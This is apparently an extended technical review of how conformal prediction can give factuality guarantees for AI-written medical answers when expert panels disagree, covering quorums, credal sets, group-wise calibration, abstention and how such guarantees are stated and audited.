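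A stricter version applies the quorum to the whole answer, so at least a share q of the doctors must each accept all the remaining claims. To satisfy four out of five doctors, the filter sorts the five doctors' cut-offs for each calibration answer from lowest to highest and takes the fourth. It then calibrates on these values as usual.

Suppose the three claims in the example have confidence scores of 5, 4 and 3. Two of the five doctors would delete nothing. Two others reject the third claim, so their cut-offs are just above 3, and the fifth rejects the second claim, so that doctor's cut-off is just above 4. A majority vote on each claim would also delete nothing. Satisfying three or four of the doctors requires deleting the third claim, and satisfying all five requires deleting the second as well.

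In *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025) proved a guarantee of this kind for lists of labels. The list covers at least a share 1 − α of the experts' labels on at least a share 1 − β of questions. They point out that the same calibration works for any method with a single setting that makes its output steadily more cautious. A text filter's cut-off is such a setting, because raising it can't make a doctor reject an answer they already accept.

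This promise is much stronger than aggregated coverage. If at least 80% of the panel accepts 90% of answers, aggregated coverage is at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. But 90% aggregated coverage guarantees only that 80% of the panel accepts about half of the answers, because just over a fifth of the doctors might reject nearly half of the answers while nobody rejects the rest.

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested conformal methods on data sets with several annotators per item. For microscope images of mouse bone, four standard methods all had average coverage of about 90%, but their lists contained at least 90% of the annotators' labels on only 74% to 79% of images.

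### Panel size

A quorum applies to a particular panel, which may not represent the whole profession. If 90% of doctors accept a claim, the chance that five randomly chosen doctors all accept it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The table gives the chance that a claim passes for other panels and levels of support.

| Panel | 90% support, unanimity | 90% support, 80% quorum | 70% support, unanimity | 70% support, 80% quorum |
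|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 doctors | 73% | 73% | 34% | 34% |
| 5 doctors | 59% | 92% | 17% | 53% |
| 10 doctors | 35% | 93% | 3% | 38% |
| 20 doctors | 12% | 96% | under 0.1% | 24% |

Unanimity is harder to reach on a larger panel, so a promise that "all the doctors agreed" means little without the number of doctors. An 80% quorum works better, because a larger panel is more likely to pass the claims that more than 80% of the profession accepts and to reject the others. On a small panel, rounding can turn a quorum into unanimity, since an 80% quorum of three doctors requires all three and a 90% quorum of five requires all five.

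Disagreement among experts lowers acceptance of whole answers more than of single claims. If an answer contains five claims that each have 90% support, and doctors dissent independently, a panel of five will unanimously accept all five claims only 7% of the time.

One advantage of a strict quorum is that it can catch false claims that some labelers mistakenly accept. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026), which filters answers that several language models write together, estimates that its automatic labels miss about one unsupported claim in three. If three people each independently missed a third of false claims, a rule that keeps only claims all three accept would miss about one false claim in 27. But if each person also independently rejected 5% of true claims, the rule would remove about 14% of them. It would also miss false claims that everyone believes.

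### Satisfying each doctor separately

A list can meet a high quorum and still leave out the same doctor's diagnosis every time. If nine doctors in ten always diagnose a mole and the tenth always suspects melanoma, a list that contains only "mole" meets a 90% quorum on every photograph. A hospital could instead promise each doctor on its panel that the list will include their diagnosis at least 90% of the time.

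Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, give a method that fits this purpose, although they had fairness and changing populations in mind. They want coverage to hold whichever of several sources a new case comes from. For each possible answer, their method calculates a p-value under each source and keeps the largest, so the list includes every answer that would be listed for at least one source. Treating each doctor as a source would put melanoma on the list for at least 90% of the photographs, so that coverage holds for the tenth doctor.

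For filtered text, the hospital would calculate a cut-off from each doctor's labels and use the highest. Every doctor would then accept at least 90% of answers. But they might reject different answers, so as few as half of the answers might be acceptable to all five. The guarantee covers only the doctors who supplied labels. Each of them must label at least nine answers for a 90% guarantee to be possible, and many more for the filter to keep much text.

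However, one eccentric or careless doctor can lengthen every list. Simply combining the lists for each source also produces longer lists than necessary. Yang and Jin therefore train the scores to account for the combination, which greatly shortened the lists in their experiments. Some were about as short as lists calibrated for a single source with standard scores.

### Conformal credal sets

A patient who reads a filtered answer doesn't learn which claims are missing or how the doctors split on them. Another approach is to predict the split. A credal set is a set of probability distributions over the possible labels, used when nobody knows which one is right. With yes-or-no labels, each distribution is the share of doctors who accept a claim, so a credal set can be a range such as 55% to 85%.

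The range can express two kinds of uncertainty. A narrow range around 60% expresses high confidence that doctors disagree, while a range from 5% to 95% leaves open whether they do. Statisticians call the spread of the experts' answers aleatoric uncertainty and uncertainty about that spread epistemic uncertainty.

Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, calibrate such sets by treating the whole distribution of votes as the label.

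1. For each calibration item, record the share of annotators who chose each label.
2. Have a model predict those shares.
3. Score the item by the distance between the prediction and the recorded shares.
4. Set the threshold from these scores as in split conformal prediction.
5. For a new item, include every distribution whose distance from the prediction is no greater than the threshold.

One of their distances is total variation,

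½ × Σₖ |λₖ − gₖ|,

where λₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k and gₖ is the model's prediction. If the model predicts 70%, 20% and 10% for three labels and the annotators split 50%, 30% and 20%, the score is ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2. With yes-or-no labels, the score is simply the error in the predicted share. A threshold of 0.15 turns a prediction of 70% into a range of 55% to 85%.

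If the items and their vote distributions are exchangeable, then by the usual ranking argument the set contains the new item's vote distribution with probability at least 1 − α.

With total variation, the threshold is the same for every item, so easy and hard claims get equally wide ranges. An alternative score uses a model that predicts how likely each possible split is. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the recorded split's likelihood to that of the most likely split. Sets based on this score can be smaller when the model assigns most of the probability to a few splits.

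Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier tested their method on ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They calibrated on 500 items and tested on another 500, with ten random splits. With every score they used, the sets on average contained the recorded distribution at least as often as promised, but some sets were very large. With a target of 80%, the sets for three example items contained between 6% and 47% of all possible distributions, depending on the item and the score.

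The term "credal set" also covers sets built without a record of disagreement. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, construct them from the p-values of ordinary conformal prediction with one label per item. The size of such a set reflects label variation, model error and the small size of the calibration set together, so it can't show whether experts disagree.

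For an AI answer with several claims, a hospital would want every claim's range to be right at once. It could score each calibration answer by the largest error among its claims. In at least 90% of new answers, every claim's vote share would then fall within its range. The hospital could keep the disputed shingles claim and add that, for example, between 45% and 75% of doctors would accept it. This extension to text is also derived from the standard theorem, and how wide the ranges would be in practice is unknown.

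### When only a few experts vote

The guarantee for credal sets covers the votes of a panel like the one used for calibration. Those votes are close to the views of the wider population when 100 annotators label each item, but can differ greatly from them when the panel is five doctors.

To cover the wider population's distribution, Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier assume bounded noise. For every item, the score based on the panel's votes must be within ε of the score based on the true distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ. The hospital then calibrates at a stricter error level,

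α̃ = (α − δ) / (1 − δ),

and adds ε to the threshold. With α at 10% and δ at 5%, α̃ is 5.3%.

For small panels, ε is too large to be useful. Suppose the profession is evenly divided on a claim and the model correctly predicts this. A panel of five will be unanimous 6.25% of the time, which puts its vote share 50 percentage points from the truth. Because this happens more than 5% of the time, ε has to exceed 50 points, and a range that wide on either side of an even split includes every possible vote share. With 100 doctors, ε would be about 11 points. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier say standard statistical methods may help to choose ε and δ for vote shares, but the choice remains an open problem in general.

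The sets may cover the true distribution without this correction, because noisy votes usually raise the threshold. In a simulation with three to ten labels, the researchers drew 1, 5, 10 or 100 votes per item from a known distribution. The uncorrected sets reached the 90% target for the true distribution in almost every setting, even with one vote per item, and the threshold fell as the number of votes increased.

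Such sets can be valid but useless. Suppose 70% of doctors accept every claim in a collection, and the model correctly predicts 70% for each. With one vote per claim, the score is 0.3 when the doctor accepts and 0.7 when the doctor rejects. Because 30% of scores are 0.7, the threshold for 90% coverage is also 0.7, and the range for every new claim runs from 0% to 100%. The simulation drew each vote independently, so it didn't test what happens when experts share a bias.

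### From a credal set to a shortlist

Doctors may find a list of diagnoses easier to use than a set of distributions. Suppose a credal set puts the probability of diagnosis A between 60% and 70%, B between 30% and 40%, and C between 0% and 10%. Since C's probability is at most 10%, a list of A and B covers at least 90% of the probability, whichever distribution in the set is right.

*Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) chooses the smallest list that leaves out at most a share δ of the probability under every distribution in the credal set. If the credal set contains the experts' distribution with probability 1 − α, the list's aggregated coverage is at least (1 − α)(1 − δ). Setting both α and δ to 5% gives a lower bound of just over 90%.

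They tested the method on 1,947 of the dermatology cases that Stutz and colleagues had used earlier, but with three levels of risk instead of 419 conditions. Coverage was above the target, and the lists were usually shorter than those from an earlier method that also starts from credal sets. However, that earlier method generally gives longer lists than Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which draws labels at random, so the experiments don't show that credal sets give shorter lists than random draws. The algorithm also checks every possible combination of labels. There are eight combinations with three risk levels, but with 419 conditions the number would have 127 digits.

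Caprio and colleagues also use credal sets to separate the experts' disagreement from the model's ignorance, with mixed results. A common measure of the experts' disagreement is the lowest entropy of any distribution in the set. In both of their worked examples, the set included a distribution in which every dermatologist would say "medium risk", so the measured disagreement was zero and all the uncertainty counted as the model's ignorance.

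Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues give each label a probability of going on the list. They choose the probabilities that make the list as short as possible on average while covering enough of every distribution in the credal set. If the credal set isn't guaranteed to contain the experts' distribution, they also calibrate how much the list must cover. The table shows their results when lists had to cover at least 90% of the annotators' labels on at least 90% of items. Each cell gives the share of items on which the list covered at least 90% of the annotators' labels, followed by the average list length.

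| Calibration | Photographs (10 labels) | Sentence pairs (3 labels) | MRI scan quality (2 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52%, 1.09 | 61%, 2.00 | 33%, 1.36 |
| One label per item | 52%, 1.09 | 90%, 2.35 | 77%, 1.81 |
| Distribution of votes | 90%, 1.45 | 91%, 2.40 | 94%, 1.93 |

One randomly chosen label per item is enough for aggregated coverage, but a guarantee about the share of experts needs several labels per item. For photographs, calibrating with one label made no difference. In the MRI results, the lists under a stricter guarantee contained an average of 1.93 of the two possible labels, so they rarely narrowed down the answer.

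Building a set that covers the distribution and then deriving a list from it can produce a much longer list than calibrating the list directly. For photographs, credal sets with a 90% guarantee led to lists of 6.55 categories on average, compared with 1.45 for direct calibration.

Randomness also weakens the guarantee. On the MRI scans, lists derived from the guaranteed credal sets averaged exactly 1.80 labels and met the standard on every scan. Listing each of the two labels with a 90% chance, whatever the scan shows, would give the same figures. This method covers 90% of the experts' labels on average over the random draws, but it leaves out both labels on 1% of scans. Two patients with identical scans could also get different lists, which a hospital would probably find hard to defend.

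### Training models on several experts' labels

Two studies from 2026 use credal sets before calibration, when training the model. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) treats the most popular label's vote share as its minimum probability and leaves the rest of the probability open. If three of five doctors accept a claim, the training label gives the claim at least a 60% probability of being true. The model has two outputs, one trained on the least favorable distribution that fits this label and the other on the most favorable. The distance between the two outputs is an uncertainty score that can help decide which cases to send to a person.

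Their error bound assumes that each training label allows for the true distribution, which is doubtful with small panels. When all five doctors on a panel accept a claim, the training label is "100% true" and allows nothing else. If 90% of the profession accepts the claim, all five will accept it 59% of the time, and the label will then exclude the true distribution. The method also gives a three-to-two split the same training label as a 60-to-40 split among 100 doctors, although the larger panel is much better evidence of what the profession thinks.

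Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Credal Learning*, treat each annotator as a separate way of labelling the data. Their credal set contains every mixture of annotators. When the mix of cases is fixed, the set's size equals the highest rate of disagreement between any two annotators, which is easy to measure. They train the model to do as well as possible for the annotator it suits least.

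They also show that disagreement can stay hidden until the mix of cases changes. In a simulation, two annotators used different cutoffs on a scale to separate two labels. Their disagreement mattered little when most cases fell outside the range between the cutoffs, but it became apparent when the cases shifted modestly towards that range. Neither study provides a coverage guarantee, so a hospital would still need to calibrate the trained model.

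### Comparing the targets

The table compares the possible guarantees for filtered text at a 90% level with a panel of five. The last column comes from a simplified calculation. It assumes that 90% of doctors accept each claim, that they dissent independently, and that the filter can't detect which claims they dispute and keeps the same number of claims from every answer.

| What at least 90% of answers satisfy | Labels needed | Claims the filter can keep |
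|---|---|---|
| A majority accepts each claim | Vote counts for each claim | 12 |
| A majority of doctors accept the whole answer | Every doctor's labels for each answer | 2 |
| A randomly chosen doctor accepts the whole answer | One random doctor's labels for each answer | 1 |
| Four of the five doctors accept the whole answer | Every doctor's labels for each answer | 1 |
| Each named doctor accepts the whole answer, considered separately | A calibration set from each doctor | 1 |
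| All five doctors accept the whole answer | Whether anyone rejected each claim | 0 |
| Every claim's predicted range contains the panel's vote share | Vote counts, preferably from a large panel | All, with a range for each |

A real filter should keep more claims, because its confidence scores give some indication of which ones doctors will dispute, and because the same few people often dissent. The gap between 12 claims and two is still large, given that both rows describe a majority of the same five doctors. When votes are counted claim by claim, every claim can win a majority even though most of the doctors object to at least one. A hospital that promises answers "most doctors would accept" should therefore count the doctors who accept the whole answer.

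## Stating a guarantee and checking one

A system can meet a 90% guarantee and still fail often on the questions that divide experts. Suppose that 80% of the questions a hospital's system receives are settled and 20% are disputed. If, by the hospital's chosen standard, the system answers 98% of settled questions correctly but only 58% of disputed ones, overall coverage is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%. Disputed questions then produce 84% of the failures. A patient who asks a disputed question has a 42% chance of getting an incorrect answer, but can't learn this from the 90% figure alone.

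Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every question. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee exactly this from a finite calibration set without strong assumptions. A calibration set rarely contains the same question twice, so it can't show how often the system fails on any one question. A filter that had to be safe on every possible question would delete nearly everything.

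### Guarantees that vary with the question

A more realistic aim is 90% coverage within each of several groups of questions. Noh and colleagues calibrate a separate cut-off for each group, such as each type of medical question, so every group needs enough labels. If a group has only 20 calibration answers, its cut-off is the second highest of their 20 scores, and changing one or two labels can change it a lot.

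The method of Cherian and colleagues allows groups to overlap and lets the cut-off depend on several features at once.

1. The hospital chooses features that it can compute from the question and the unfiltered answer, such as the topic, the length or the average confidence score.
2. The method fits a formula that predicts each calibration answer's cut-off from these features. For 90% coverage, the fit has a penalty of 0.9 for each unit by which the formula is too low and 0.1 for each unit by which it is too high. This pushes the formula above about 90% of the cut-offs.
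3. The new question's own cut-off is unknown, so the method repeats the fit with trial values in its place. It uses the highest trial value that doesn't exceed the formula's prediction.

If one of the features records whether a question belongs to a certain group, the guarantee holds within that group. With no features, the method gives the ordinary marginal guarantee. Cherian and colleagues tested the difference on short biographies, allowing up to three false claims in each. With a single cut-off, the failure rate varied with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Grouping by page views brought every group's failure rate close to the target, but the filter then kept fewer claims about obscure people.

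Their other method adjusts the guaranteed level instead of the amount of text, and it produced the 63% guarantee for the shingles answer. It learns from separate data which error level would let the filter keep at least 70% of an answer's claims, then calibrates the stated levels. Among similar questions, answers with a stated level between 70% and 80% should be correct that often. On medical questions, the stated levels ranged from 50% to 85%.

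This takes a lot of labels. Cherian and colleagues used 1,421 answers for training and 2,354 for calibration, far more than most expert panels could check. Noh and colleagues object that a varying error level is unsuitable for high-stakes uses that need a fixed guarantee, but they acknowledge that stronger guarantees for groups tend to leave less text in the answer. On disputed questions, a fixed 90% level usually requires deleting the disputed claims. A varying level can keep them, but the patient needs to see the lower figure next to the answer.

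Neither method can use doctors' disagreement as a feature, because no panel has voted on a new question. The hospital has to predict whether doctors would disagree. The best predictor Borgohain and Mariathas built for HealthBench ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Such a weak predictor hides most of the difference in coverage between disputed and settled questions. Suppose it flags 60% of disputed questions and 40% of settled ones. In the hospital example, coverage would be 87% on flagged questions and 92% on the rest, a gap of five percentage points when the real one is 40. Bringing both flagged and unflagged questions to 90% would do little for patients with disputed questions.

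The hospital can calibrate one cut-off on all the questions and another on only the disputed ones, then apply the stricter of the two to every new question, so it doesn't have to predict which ones are disputed. By the usual ranking argument, coverage is at least 90% both overall and on disputed questions. The drawback is that answers to settled questions lose claims that no doctor would dispute.

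### Whether the target is reachable

Some targets are out of reach however good the calibration is. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, considers systems that either give an answer or abstain. If a system's average error is μ and the answers it gives may have an average error of at most α, it must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of questions. The best possible system would abstain only on answers that are completely wrong, and the formula gives the number it would have to withhold. The largest model that Kotte tested had an average error of 24% when picking out names in news articles. To reach 10%, it would have to abstain on at least 15.6% of its inputs.

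A system may have to withhold far more answers to disputed questions than this minimum, because there may be no completely wrong answers to withhold. Suppose an answer's error is the share of doctors who would reject it, and 42% of doctors would reject each answer to a disputed question. The average error is then 42% whichever of these answers the system gives, so it can reach 10% on disputed questions only by answering none of those questions. A sharper version of Kotte's formula, which replaces the 1 with the highest error that any answer can have, gives the same result: (0.42 − 0.10) / (0.42 − 0.10) = 100%.

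Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and target error. The most successful of three statistical methods certified only 80, all of which stayed within their target error in the main test. Even on data sets with fixed answer keys, where expert disagreement wasn't an obstacle, the models made too many mistakes for most of the targets. Kotte therefore recommends measuring the average error before calibration, and again before using the system on a new kind of question.

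### A model wording

Vague accuracy claims have already caused legal trouble. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a healthcare AI company whose software summarises patient records, over allegations that it had made misleading claims about its products' accuracy (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000 (Healthcare IT News, *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*). It denied wrongdoing. The settlement requires it either to disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated, or to hire an independent auditor.

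Such a rate alone doesn't specify what counts as severe, who decides, or whether the 100,000 are claims or whole summaries. It would also be very hard to establish. Even if checkers found no errors, they would have to examine about 300,000 items to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. Doctors who compared AI-written claims with Cochrane reviews needed about six minutes per fact, and at that pace checking them all would take about 30,000 hours.

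Nonbinding draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in January 2025, is a useful model for stating a guarantee. It recommends that a device's labeling describe where the test data came from, the sample size, and the criteria or expertise behind the reference standard. It also recommends including confidence intervals, results for important subgroups and known limitations.

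A factuality guarantee needs much of the same information, plus the rule for combining experts' answers. A basic version could read:

> On average over [population of questions], at least [1 − α] of answers contain no claim that [rule for combining votes] of [experts] would reject. The experts labelled the calibration answers in [month and year].

Suppose a hospital advertises a vaccine assistant as "90% factual". With invented details, the full statement might be:

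> On average across the vaccine questions that adults send through our website, at least 90% of filtered answers contain no claim that three or more of a panel of five general practitioners would reject. The panel members separately labelled 400 answers in May 2026, consulting the national vaccination guideline. In September 2026 a second panel found that 90% of test answers met this standard. The figure was 98% on questions where doctors had agreed in a separate review and 58% on the rest. The filter removed a third of all claims and left 6% of answers empty.

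Changing any of these details can change the guarantee. Infectious disease specialists might reject claims that general practitioners accept. Requiring a quorum of four doctors, or the approval of one chosen at random, would set a different standard from a majority vote on each claim. The date matters because medical advice changes. Until late 2017, US guidance recommended a single dose of an older shingles vaccine from the age of 60. Doctors who labelled answers then would have rejected the claim that adults should have two doses from the age of 50.

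A guarantee that holds on average can still fail for a particular hospital's filter. A hospital that calibrates once on 99 answers, using the 90th smallest cut-off, has a 46% chance of getting a filter whose long-run coverage is below 90%. To be 95% confident that its own filter reaches 90%, it would have to use the 95th smallest cut-off, which deletes more text. A guarantee of 90% coverage "with 95% confidence" is therefore considerably stronger than a guarantee of 90% on average.

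### Checks for a reader

If the experts' votes are published, a reader can recalculate the guarantee under a different rule for counting them. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* recommends releasing every expert's label and scoring models against the vote shares. An image that six of ten experts call positive would then count as 0.6 of a positive and 0.4 of a negative.

This scoring changed which of four neural networks came first on several medical imaging tasks. One method for finding mislabelled images dropped from second place to near the bottom. The rankings also varied less when the researchers resampled the annotations. For filtered text, the equivalent is to report aggregated coverage. The study acknowledges that privacy or legal rules may prevent the release of some votes, and that the clinical effect of choosing models this way is still unknown.

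An auditor should also break down results by how far experts agree, and include enough disputed questions for the breakdown to be informative. In the hospital example, a random test of 100 answers would include about 20 disputed ones. If 58% of those were correct, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 36% to 80%. With 200 disputed answers, it would run from 51% to 65%. The auditor can save effort by including more disputed questions than a random sample would, then weighting them by their normal share in the overall figure.

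The votes used to sort questions into settled and disputed should not also be used to grade the answers. Otherwise, a doctor who rejects a claim by mistake would both make the question look disputed and lower the answer's grade, exaggerating the difference in grades between settled and disputed questions.

A new panel of doctors should grade the test answers without seeing the calibration panel's labels, because reusing the calibration panel can't show whether other doctors share its standards.

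Abstention should be reported alongside coverage because an empty answer counts as correct. Chen and colleagues propose reporting the share of answers that keep at least one claim, and the share of those that are correct. Suppose a filter removes every claim from 40 of 100 answers, and 50 of the other 60 contain no false claim. Coverage is 90%, but only 83% of the non-empty answers that patients receive are correct.

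An answer can also keep several true claims but lose the one the reader needs. Chen and colleagues therefore measure whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question. The shingles answer would probably fail this test without its disputed claim.

Finally, a reader should check when the experts last updated their labels. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 cases in which a model's judgement of a source differed from the recorded label. In 28 of them, the label was wrong or out of date.

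The mix of questions can also change. When Kotte calibrated systems on one data set and used them on another, 14 of 16 exceeded their error limit. Average error was at least 40% on every new data set, against a limit of 10%. A monitor that kept receiving correct labels, and abstained whenever it couldn't confirm that errors were within the limit, never exceeded it. It needed labels for the answers it withheld as well as those it gave. Kotte proves that without labels for withheld answers, no method that ever answers can guarantee staying within the limit under every possible change. A hospital should therefore have doctors regularly label a random sample of answers taken before any are withheld.

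### Removing, weakening or reporting a disputed claim

A hospital that knows a claim is disputed has three main options. The table applies them to the claim that people need the shingles vaccine once in their lifetime.

| Option | What the patient reads | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the claim | Nothing about repeat vaccination | The answer no longer addresses the question |
| Weaken the claim | A healthy adult who has completed the two-dose course doesn't currently need a repeat. | Patients outside this group learn nothing |
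| Report the dispute | Sources differ on whether one course is enough, because people who had an older vaccine may need the newer one. | The answer may exaggerate the dispute |

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) presents a way to weaken a language model's claims with a guarantee. The model answers the same question 100 times, and the method groups answers that mean the same thing. It starts with the most common answer, adds the answers closest to it in meaning, and writes a vaguer claim that covers them all. When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model most often said Kiev, and a vaguer version was "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine".

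Calibration determines how many of the 100 answers the claim must cover. The method tests each setting on labelled questions and keeps those with strong evidence that the error rate is below the limit. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, a small open model that answered less specifically was correct more often than GPT-4o. However, the researchers' measure of informativeness fell steadily as the claims became vaguer.

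This approach measures the model's uncertainty, which may be only weakly related to how uncertain the experts are. A model could give the same answer 100 times to a question that divides doctors. A hospital could instead start from the doctors' own answers, but a claim consistent with all of them may be too vague to be useful. If some dermatologists see a mole and others a melanoma, they would all accept "a pigmented patch of skin", but that description wouldn't help anyone decide whether to treat it.

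The best option therefore depends on why doctors disagree. If they have different patients in mind, as with the shingles claim, specifying which patients it covers can satisfy all of them and still answer the question. If they understand the claim the same way and still disagree, a patient will usually learn more from a report of the dispute than from a vague statement. Removing the claim makes most sense when nearly all of them reject it.

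### Measuring whether an answer reports a dispute

ConflictScore measures how well an AI answer reflects disagreement among its sources. A language model splits the answer into claims and labels each claim as supported by, contradicted by or irrelevant to each source. A claim is in conflict if at least one source supports it and at least one contradicts it. Liu and colleagues calculate two scores from these labels, and lower is better for both.

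- ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims in conflict. In their main example, four of six claims are, so the score is 0.67.
- ConflictScore-Ratio divides the number of sources that contradict a claim by the number that support or contradict it, then averages the result over all claims.

Suppose five sources all support the first two claims in the shingles answer, but only three of them support the "once in their lifetime" claim and the other two contradict it. The count score is 1/3, or 0.33, and the ratio score is (0 + 0 + 0.4) / 3, or 0.13. Many older factuality measures would give this answer a perfect score because at least one source supports each claim.

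A source counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. If the answer says that one course is enough for most people but that some who had an older vaccine may need the newer one, all five sources support some part of the sentence. Both scores then fall to zero, so answers that acknowledge a dispute do better on this measure.

In a test on 2,293 examples, the method was right 93% of the time about whether sources conflicted. Liu and colleagues then had three language models write reports from conflicting web pages. About half of the claims in these reports were in conflict, and detailed instructions to hedge and mention disagreements made little difference. The scoring may account for some of this conflict. The software may split a sentence such as "one source recommends the treatment and another advises against it" into two claims, each contradicted by the other side,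 so a balanced report can score badly.

The measure also gives every source equal weight. In one test, a model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore, where only importing and selling it are banned. After receiving feedback about conflicts, it switched to the wrong answer because several web pages said that chewing gum was illegal. Such feedback still helped overall, raising one model's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from 84.9% to 89.0%.

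ConflictScore can detect an answer that hides a dispute, but the partial-support rule also keeps it from detecting one that exaggerates a dispute. Any source on either side partially supports the sentence "some experts accept this and others reject it," so that sentence could score perfectly even if 99 sources agreed and one didn't.

"Experts disagree on this" is a factual claim, and a panel can check it once the hospital defines disagreement. Suppose disagreement means that at least 20% of doctors reject the claim. On a panel of five, one dissenter meets that threshold. Using a larger panel mainly reduces false reports of disagreement. If only 10% of all doctors reject the claim, a panel of five will still report a dispute 41% of the time, compared with 13% for a panel of 20. If 40% reject it, the two panels will report a dispute 92% and 98% of the time.

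A hospital can include reports of disagreement in its factuality guarantee, but the ordinary filter's proof no longer applies. That proof assumes that the filter only deletes claims, which can't make a correct answer incorrect, but replacing a true claim with "doctors disagree on this" introduces an error if the doctors actually agree. The hospital would need a calibration method that tests each setting separately, as Jiang and colleagues did for vaguer claims, and doctors would have to label the reports of disagreement along with the answer's other claims.
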